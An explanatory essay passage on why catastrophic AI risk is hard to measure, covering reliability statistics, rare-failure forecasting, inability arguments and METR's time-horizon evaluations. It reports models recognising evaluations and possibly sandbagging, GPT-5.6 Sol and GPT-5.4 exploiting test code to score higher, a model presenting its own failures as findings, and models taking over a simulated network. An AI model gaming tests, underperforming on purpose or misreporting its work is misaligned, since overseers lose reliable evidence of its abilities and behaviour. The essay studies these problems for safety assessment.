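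The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that the system meets the limit also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A thousand trials without a failure put an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, so a model handling a billion queries a day could still fail three million times daily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this kind of projection from tests to sustained use, treating each response as an independent trial.

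### What the makers of aircraft and cars found

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. The usual target for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years, before failing. With 10,000 of these computers running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

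They also asked whether engineers could extrapolate from the improvement seen as bugs are fixed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. Even if that trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the airliner standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

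Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it survives a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An observer who wants even odds that it will survive a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000, must essentially believe before testing starts that it will last that long.

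Littlewood and Strigini noted in a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts then shifted to the test equipment and the method of judging whether each output was correct. The same doubts apply to language models when a program or another model marks their outputs. If the marker overlooks a whole kind of failure, even millions of clean results give no evidence of whether that kind of failure occurs.

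Self-driving cars have a more modest target, because human drivers kill people fairly often. In the United States in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches that rate, again by the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers, if they are, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Testing works well for frequent harms such as injuries, which are about 70 times more common than deaths. A self-driving car would need 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches human drivers.

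### Starting from prior evidence

On an engineering mailing list, under the heading *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a co-author of a later reanalysis objected to Kalra and Paddock that nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it. The co-author argued that developers take many precautions first, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify.

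Bayesian statistics can combine the two. Before testing, an assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates. These probabilities are called a *prior*, and the assessor revises them as results arrive. But almost nobody can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare the answer depends heavily on it. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the system meets its design goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least reassuring answer.

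Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to cars. Call the design goal ε, the prior confidence in it θ, and the failure rate that the company wants to rule out p. With no failures, the worst prior places all of θ exactly at the goal and all the remaining doubt at p, where clean driving has the most trouble exposing it. Confidence after n clean miles is then

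θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the company wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If the company is 90% confident before testing that the car meets the goal, it needs 69 million clean miles instead of 275 million. If it is 10% confident, it needs 476 million. No amount of clean driving would support a claim that the car is safer than the goal, because the assessor began with no evidence for that claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out similar worst cases for the chance that software will run without failure in future.

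The saving comes from the prior, because in the favourable case the 69 million miles only reduce the doubt from 10% to 5%. Other evidence must justify the initial 90% confidence. For a car, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple backup system, built without machine learning, that stops the vehicle safely and that engineers can verify by conventional means. The assessor would also need a track record showing how often similar systems, verified in the same way, were free of dangerous faults. Such records build up slowly. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all ten of its projects, the next project still has a one in twelve chance of failing.

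AI developers have little evidence of this kind. They have no population of comparable models with known rates of catastrophic failure, and good results on earlier tests are not independent evidence if those tests share the new tests' weaknesses.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Each response from a language model either shows a dangerous behaviour or does not. Jones and colleagues get more information from a test by estimating each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. A query that drew ten refusals may still have a one in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful response, and most of the danger in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

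To forecast those, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out values close to zero. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores:

ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b

Here ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds, and a and b are constants fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4, and on this line it halves again with every further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest in 100,000 should have 10⁻¹.

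Jones and colleagues checked the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. In another experiment, they gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of how often the instructions would lead it to choose the bad option were off by about a factor of ten, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

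These results are impressive for so little data, but they are estimates. The method underestimated the risk of the worst query 34% of the time, which is too often for a safety case that needs an upper limit. Most of the misuse experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, although a smaller experiment with sampled responses gave similar results.

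*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the line. The first is that scores keep following the line beyond the range of the test, which they would not do if, for instance, they followed a bell curve. The second is that the test includes the kinds of task that will score highest in use. If one kind makes up a ten-thousandth of all tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss it nine times in ten, while a deployment of a million will include about a hundred tasks of that kind. The line then describes only the other tasks, and the forecast risk can be far too low. Even on natural prompts, the highest scores in deployment were above the fitted line.

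Other work from 2026 makes rare failures easier to measure directly, through *importance sampling*. Researchers alter a model so that it fails often, collect failures from the altered version, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by steering the model towards harmful behaviour. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), by Yang, Mittal and colleagues, adjusts the model's parameters instead. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two small models. For the rarest events in their simplest setting, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates on the smaller model were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

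*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) makes failures more frequent by partly reversing the effect of safety training, then extrapolates back to the original model. With about 1,000 labelled runs, this method could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, and 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

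With importance sampling, the amount of testing needed to measure a failure's probability depends less on how rare the failure is. Someone still has to specify the failure in advance, and Yang and colleagues hold the prompt fixed, so their figure covers only the randomness in the model's responses. If the altered model never produces one of the ways the failure can happen, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the samples will show the error.

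### Tests that differ from use

A failure rate applies only to a system in a particular setting. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert one figure into the other. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and that users find new tasks for it.

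Developers can narrow the gap by testing on records of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) has a new model continue the beginnings of real conversations. An automated audit of this kind would have revealed a new type of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 before release. Using recent conversations may reduce the prediction error, but much of the remaining error came from differences between the simulated and real settings. These differences were the main source of error in the categories where predictions were worst. Replaying past conversations also cannot show what a model would do with an opportunity that no past user has given it, and many routes to catastrophe involve such an opportunity.

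Developers also change the system by retraining models, rewriting their instructions and connecting them to new tools. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of a car's clean record carries over to an updated version. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles that its own safety claim required. If assessors are 99% confident that the update is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million. If they are only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, which is more than if they had started afresh. This is because the worst case consistent with their beliefs is an excellent old version and a poor new one, and each clean mile by the old version makes that case look more likely.

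### Failures that come together

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. If a system fails once per million trials on average, but its failures come in runs of a thousand, then a run begins only once in a billion trials. Testers then need three billion trials, not three million, to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied assessors who doubt that trials are independent. In some of their cases, a record with no failures justified less confidence than a record with a few, and an assessor who wasn't confident enough at the outset eventually became less confident as more tests passed without failure.

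Language model failures often cluster on particular prompts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) examined repeated responses to a set of harmful requests. With 90% probability, the set contained at least one request that the model handled safely less than 2% of the time. Anyone who found such a request could get a harmful answer almost every time. A single run through the whole set would have made the model look more reliable than it was.

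Clustering matters most when many copies of a model run at once. Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. If three versions each independently fail on one input in a million, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested the idea with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give as one reason that some inputs are harder to handle than others, and every team's version tends to fail on the hard ones.

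Copies of an AI model have the same parameters, so they share every weakness left by training. Randomness in word choice makes their outputs vary somewhat, but it doesn't help against an input that misleads the model every time. If one input in a thousand does this, a majority vote among three copies will also fail on one input in a thousand, instead of about three in a million if the copies failed independently. For the same reason, a copy that monitors another may miss the other's errors.

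Shared weaknesses also affect how dangerous a given failure rate is. Suppose a million copies each act once an hour, and each action has a one in a million chance of going badly wrong. The failures might be isolated, at about one an hour, and people could notice and repair them. Or an event that reaches every copy, such as a date or a widely reported piece of news, might make all million fail in the same hour, about once a century. Only the second pattern threatens a whole society, but the average rate is the same in both, and tests of one copy at a time cannot distinguish them.

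### Models that recognise a test

Software can behave better because someone is measuring it, which physical systems do not normally do. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A language model could acquire a similar pattern in training without anyone programming it. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*.

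*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats. Much more capable models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what current systems can recognise.

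Recognising a test affects the result only if it changes how the model acts. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects 90% of them. Only 300,000 of three million clean trials then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the model recognises every test that offers it a chance to do serious damage, no number of clean trials of that kind can show what it would do with a real chance. The tests most relevant to catastrophe may be the easiest to recognise, because developers have to invent the situation and keep the danger fake.

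### A failure that can happen only once

Car makers learn from crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died to estimate its fatality rate to within 20%. The risk of a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples a society can't be estimated this way, because the count is zero until one happens, and afterwards there may be nobody left to use the information. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct for this survivorship problem.

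A history without catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, three years of wide use without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that catastrophes happen less than about once a year. Reaching Kent's standard of 10⁻¹⁵ a year this way would take 3 × 10¹⁵ such years, more than 200,000 times the age of the universe.

Developers can instead count lesser events, such as attempts to evade oversight in a simulated network, which can be common enough to measure. But they must then estimate how often an attempt would succeed in the real world and how often a success would grow into a catastrophe. Tests can estimate the first probability for small incidents, but nobody can measure the second through repeated trials.

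## Arguing that a system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe

Developers who cannot measure how often a system would cause a catastrophe may still be able to argue that it is safe because it lacks the capability to cause one. This is the *inability argument*. If a model lacks the skill to help design a biological weapon, it matters little how many people ask it to, or what aims it acquired in training. Supporting this argument takes far fewer trials than setting a statistical limit on rare failures, because testers look for the best performance a model can give, and a few hundred tasks may be enough to find it. If they find a level of ability that the model does not exceed, they have measured a *capability ceiling*.

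### A safety case for cyberattacks

Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the railways use a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, drafted a template for AI-assisted hacking. They chose to argue that a model is not capable enough to do harm, because this was the simplest argument and the one developers mostly relied on at the time. A developer could also argue that safeguards would stop a capable model from doing harm, or that a capable model would reliably behave well.

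A safety case breaks a claim that can't be tested directly into narrower, testable ones. The template's main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer first picks *risk models*, each a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. In one, someone with technical training but no security expertise uses the model to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

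The developer then chooses *proxy tasks*, which are scorable tests that stand in for the scenario. For hacking, these are capture-the-flag exercises, where the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Testers run the model on them, alone or with a person using it, and try to get its best performance. They compare the result with what the more skilled attacker, the apprentice, can do. If the model and its user do worse than the apprentice, the developer concludes that the model cannot raise a novice to the apprentice's level. The gap between the two results is the safety margin.

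Every step of the argument adds a premise that can fail. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to include these possible failures, or *defeaters*, in the case. The list of risk models may omit an attack that could cause a catastrophe. Under the template, developers test a model on the easiest harmful scenarios and assume that if it fails those, it will fail the harder ones too. This assumption can be wrong because AI models often don't acquire skills in the same order as people. The template has no tests for entirely new kinds of attack, so developers must watch for them after release and revise the case. That is too late if the first such attack is a catastrophe, and developers cannot take back a model's parameters once they have published them.

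Proxy tasks can overstate or understate a model's abilities. A practice exercise usually has a planted solution, which makes it easier than attacking a real network. But a model may also fail an exercise because of a detail that a real attacker would never face, in which case its low score is poor evidence of safety.

The safety margin is the weakest part of this argument. Goemans and colleagues set a qualitative standard for acceptable risk because nobody could reliably evaluate a numerical one, and they thought that tying test scores to a number would make the field look more rigorous than it was. A developer could therefore show that a model performed worse than an apprentice without knowing how much risk remained.

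### Getting the best out of a model

*Elicitation* is the attempt to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training or extra computation. Testers who fail to elicit a dangerous result can conclude that the model is incapable of it only if they assume that nobody else will do much better.

An AI agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its task, runs its commands and keeps track of earlier steps. The choice of scaffold can greatly change how capable the model appears. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, saw this when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. With METR's own scaffold, the model had even odds of completing a programming task that takes a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, METR estimated that the model had even odds only on tasks that take a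 person less than one hour. The two sets of tasks differed somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but a tester who had used only the Codex scaffold would have badly underestimated the model.

METR also allowed the model 32 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, its largest budget until then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. When results level off, testers have fair evidence that a larger budget would not help, but no evidence about methods they did not try. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, adds that tests before release cannot set an upper limit on the abilities of a system that improves through repeated attempts at a task. In the institute's own trial, with a long strategy board game, models had shown little sign of such improvement.

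A model that recognises when it is being tested could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. METR looked for signs of this in the written reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found none, but described its evidence as weak.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures how hard a task is. The model itself usually finishes much faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. For most of them, METR pays professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which has the form

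P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is one half, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which makes β about 0.8. On that curve, it would still complete about 16% of tasks that take a person 20 hours. A model can therefore sometimes complete 20-hour tasks even if its 50% horizon is far shorter.

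Tasks of the same length also differ in how reliably a model completes them. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Assessing the risk of a catastrophe requires knowing which group the dangerous task would fall into, and the time horizon doesn't show this.

### METR's bound on OpenAI's models

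In the same evaluation, METR set an upper limit on what OpenAI's models could do over the next six months. It considered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and *rogue replication*, in which an AI system acquires the money and computers it needs and keeps itself running while people try to shut it down. METR left out weapons and other misuse, and did not assess whether a model might sabotage the company that made it.

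METR started from the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which had a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It projected this forward with a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeating a calculation on many random resamplings of the same data. Each resampling gave a slightly different horizon for the model and a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models over the years. METR then moved the starting point 60 days into the past, in case OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally before the release. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the value that only one in forty exceeded. For April 2026 this came to 13 hours and 25 minutes. (Plain-text copies of the evaluation give the shift as 604 days, apparently because a footnote number has run into the figure. At METR's slower growth rate, a shift that long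 would put even the central projection above 30 hours.)

A rough check shows the result is reasonable. The projection covers about seven months, five from November to April and two from the shift. METR had earlier found that horizons doubled every seven months over the long run and every four months more recently. The slower rate gives 11 hours 40 minutes from the top of the confidence interval, and the faster rate gives about 9 hours from the central estimate. Only the faster rate applied to the top of the interval comes close to 20 hours. METR judged that most such projections would stay below 20 hours, and used that figure for comparison with the two dangers.

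METR argued that a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for either. If people need a tenth of the original working time to check and correct what an AI writes, they cannot become more than ten times faster, even if the AI writes instantly. A greater speed-up would require systems that can work almost unchecked, and a model with a 20-hour horizon fails half of its 20-hour tasks. Evading the police and fraud investigators would require even greater reliability. METR also expected models to do worse in practice than on its tests, since agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

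Twenty hours is about 1.5 times 13 hours 25 minutes, close to the factor of 1.6 that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found for air. But they had calculated the point of ignition, while METR relied on its judgement of what research and survival require. METR placed the danger above 20 hours but did not say how far above. Progress was also shrinking the margin, since at a doubling time of four months a factor of 1.5 lasts about ten weeks.

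The conclusion depended on at least six premises:

- METR's tasks, and the human times attached to them, are a good measure of difficulty.
- METR's scaffold drew out nearly everything the model could do.
- OpenAI told the truth when it said that it had not suppressed the model's abilities, had not trained it in ways that would encourage it to hide its reasoning, and had shared every technique known to improve its performance drastically.
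- OpenAI had no unreleased model much further ahead than the 60-day shift allowed for.
- No algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power would break the trend.
- Both dangers require a time horizon of more than 20 hours.

METR tested some of these. The model's horizon rose to 3 hours 50 minutes when METR counted cheating runs as successes, and to 3 hours 28 minutes when it removed seven faulty tasks. Neither change would have altered the conclusion. METR did not verify OpenAI's statements, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR also warned that it could not rule out a break in the trend.

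No one had yet shown that the tests could measure a model near the 20-hour line. METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best real model's result on each task. Even this agent reached only about 10 hours, or 15 and a half without the faulty tasks.

### How the forecast fared

The limit held for the OpenAI models that METR had measured by April. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* (Smith), an AI-generated news article, reports METR's preliminary figure for GPT-5.4 as 5.7 hours. The figure rose to 13 hours, just under the forecast, when runs in which the model exploited the test code were counted as successes. METR added the model to its public chart in April 2026. The comparison is not exact because METR (2026) had switched to a new set of tasks in January, though its new estimates for older models mostly fell within the old confidence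 intervals. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had an unreleased model above the limit.

Anthropic, meanwhile, had passed the same figure. In April it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which METR estimated to have a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR had made no forecast for Anthropic, so no prediction had failed. But a limit based on one company's past progress does not protect against a dangerous system from another company that progresses faster.

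The measurements are also less exact than a figure of 13 hours 25 minutes makes them look. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is more than METR's whole margin, although part of the error would cancel if METR had misjudged the 20-hour tasks in the same way.

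### The margin becomes unmeasurable

To locate a model's horizon, testers need tasks long enough for the model to fail, and METR was running out of them by February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the set had only 19 tasks of more than eight hours, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound was more than three times METR's 20-hour line, so the measurement could no longer show that the model was below that line.

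Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra guessed it would be more than 100 hours. Writing new tasks of that length is slow and expensive. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, and models might master the tasks before they were ready to use.

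Cotra also doubts that the time horizon remains a meaningful measure for tasks that long. A team can divide a project of several months into parts, though it can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job. If AI agents could divide long projects in the same way, a model that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole. But if it works even partly, a modest increase in the time horizon could greatly increase what a group of agents can do.

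Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own tests, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of those meant to rule out automated research. The company's February report therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, who said that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. METR reviewed the argument and accepted the conclusion, but did not think the evidence was enough to support it. The 16 knew the model well, but they were giving opinions about their employer's product. Even if they had been a random sample, their agreement would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 17% of Anthropic's researchers disagreed.

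In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to find an upper limit quickly, and could not find one. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 had sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR also relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time and evidence.

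OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated later that month, raised a different problem because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if testers discard those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of the three robust. The 71-hour figure had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

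| Model | METR's report | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 75 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 5.7 h | 13 h if exploits count as successes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 h | beyond the reliable range |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | none given | no upper limit found |
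| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 h | 71 h or over 270 h if cheating is treated differently |

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, citing the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared. In November 2025, METR had measured a model and used the trend to forecast later ones, but now it was using the trend to judge a model it could not measure. This method is sensible for making an estimate, but it cannot detect a break in the trend, which was the main way the earlier forecast could have been wrong.

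METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because if OpenAI was catching and reporting crude cheating, it would probably also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because such a model could have learned to avoid detection.

### Ceilings that fell within months

A benchmark, or standard set of test problems, is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Its results then give a lower limit on their ability but no upper limit. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to Latent Space. OpenAI's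 publication *GPT-6 Astra* also lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, and describes such results as the most that these tests can measure.

Hacking is the clearest case of an apparent capability limit that did not hold. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for them to attack. On 1 December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had taken over its most difficult network in every completed run, without human help. The network was well secured and had no deliberately planted way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR had tested in June, never succeeded.

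The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The missing safeguards are not an objection here, because an inability argument has to hold without them. A developer who cited GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in the summer as evidence of inability would have been right about that model, but would have had no basis for saying the same of its successors a few months later. The 2024 template's claim that a model cannot raise a novice to the level of an apprentice is no longer credible for the Astra models.

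### Where models still fall short

Capable models still do poorly at much ordinary professional work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards for employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and the work on every task would have had to be rejected or revised. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models under study.

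A second round included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

METR found a similar gap when it extended its tests in November to include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations to be useful. The article also reports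 that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless an evaluation could meet the bar without being useful.

This evidence supports claims of inability much better for some dangers than for others. A system that mistakes its own errors for discoveries is unlikely to run a research programme for months without supervision, or to survive for long against people trying to shut it down. METR's 2025 argument relied on weaknesses of this kind, which persist. But GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network for less than $200, even though it fell short of the standard for an employee at a research institute. Breaking into a network gives a model quick, clear feedback, much like the tasks models are trained on, and an attacker can try again after a failure.

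The shortfall, like a test score, is also not a safety margin. Hong and colleagues point out that models scoring 65% are not necessarily 65% of the way to doing the work, since they may have met only the easier requirements. One task has already been removed from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

### From ruling out dangers to rating the risk

Developers' early safety policies relied on showing that a model lacked dangerous capabilities. A policy named a capability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and required stronger safeguards unless the company could rule out that its model had it. These "rule-out" thresholds put the burden of proof on the developer, so doubt about a model led to more protection. Such doubt became common in 2025. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*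 describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with additional protections against weapons misuse. The companies could no longer rule out that the models were dangerous, though they had not proved that they were.

A threshold of this kind works as an early warning. Once a company's leading models have all crossed it, "we cannot rule it out" applies equally to slightly risky and very risky models, and safety depends on how well the safeguards work and how the model tends to behave. In 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3, which introduced regular Risk Reports, and explained the change in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. In these reports, Anthropic judges the overall risk by considering a model's abilities, the ways it might cause harm and the measures against that harm together.

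Such a report uses evidence that a capability threshold ignores, and a company can still write one when its tests no longer provide an upper limit. But the result is an estimate expressed in words. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Unlike the ratio in LA-602, this rating is not a number, so readers cannot tell how much greater a "low" risk is than a "very low" one, or whether either would satisfy a standard such as Kent's.

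Outsiders also have trouble checking the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive access to the company's internal information to judge how far AI was speeding up research there. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

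## Limits on computing power

Developers know how much computation goes into an AI system far more precisely than they know what the system can do, so several groups have proposed limiting computation. A model cannot get around such a limit by cheating on a test, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure a model's abilities.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the form computers use for decimals. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP that go into making a model, and *inference compute* is the number that go into running it. For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute as

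6 × N × D

and the inference compute for each token as

2 × N

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and then only that fraction counts towards N.

### Why a cap might seem safe

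The argument for a cap starts from the premise that less compute produces a less capable system. Systems trained with a certain amount of compute are already in wide use and have caused no catastrophe. A ban on training with more than that amount would therefore keep AI at a level that experience has shown to be safe.

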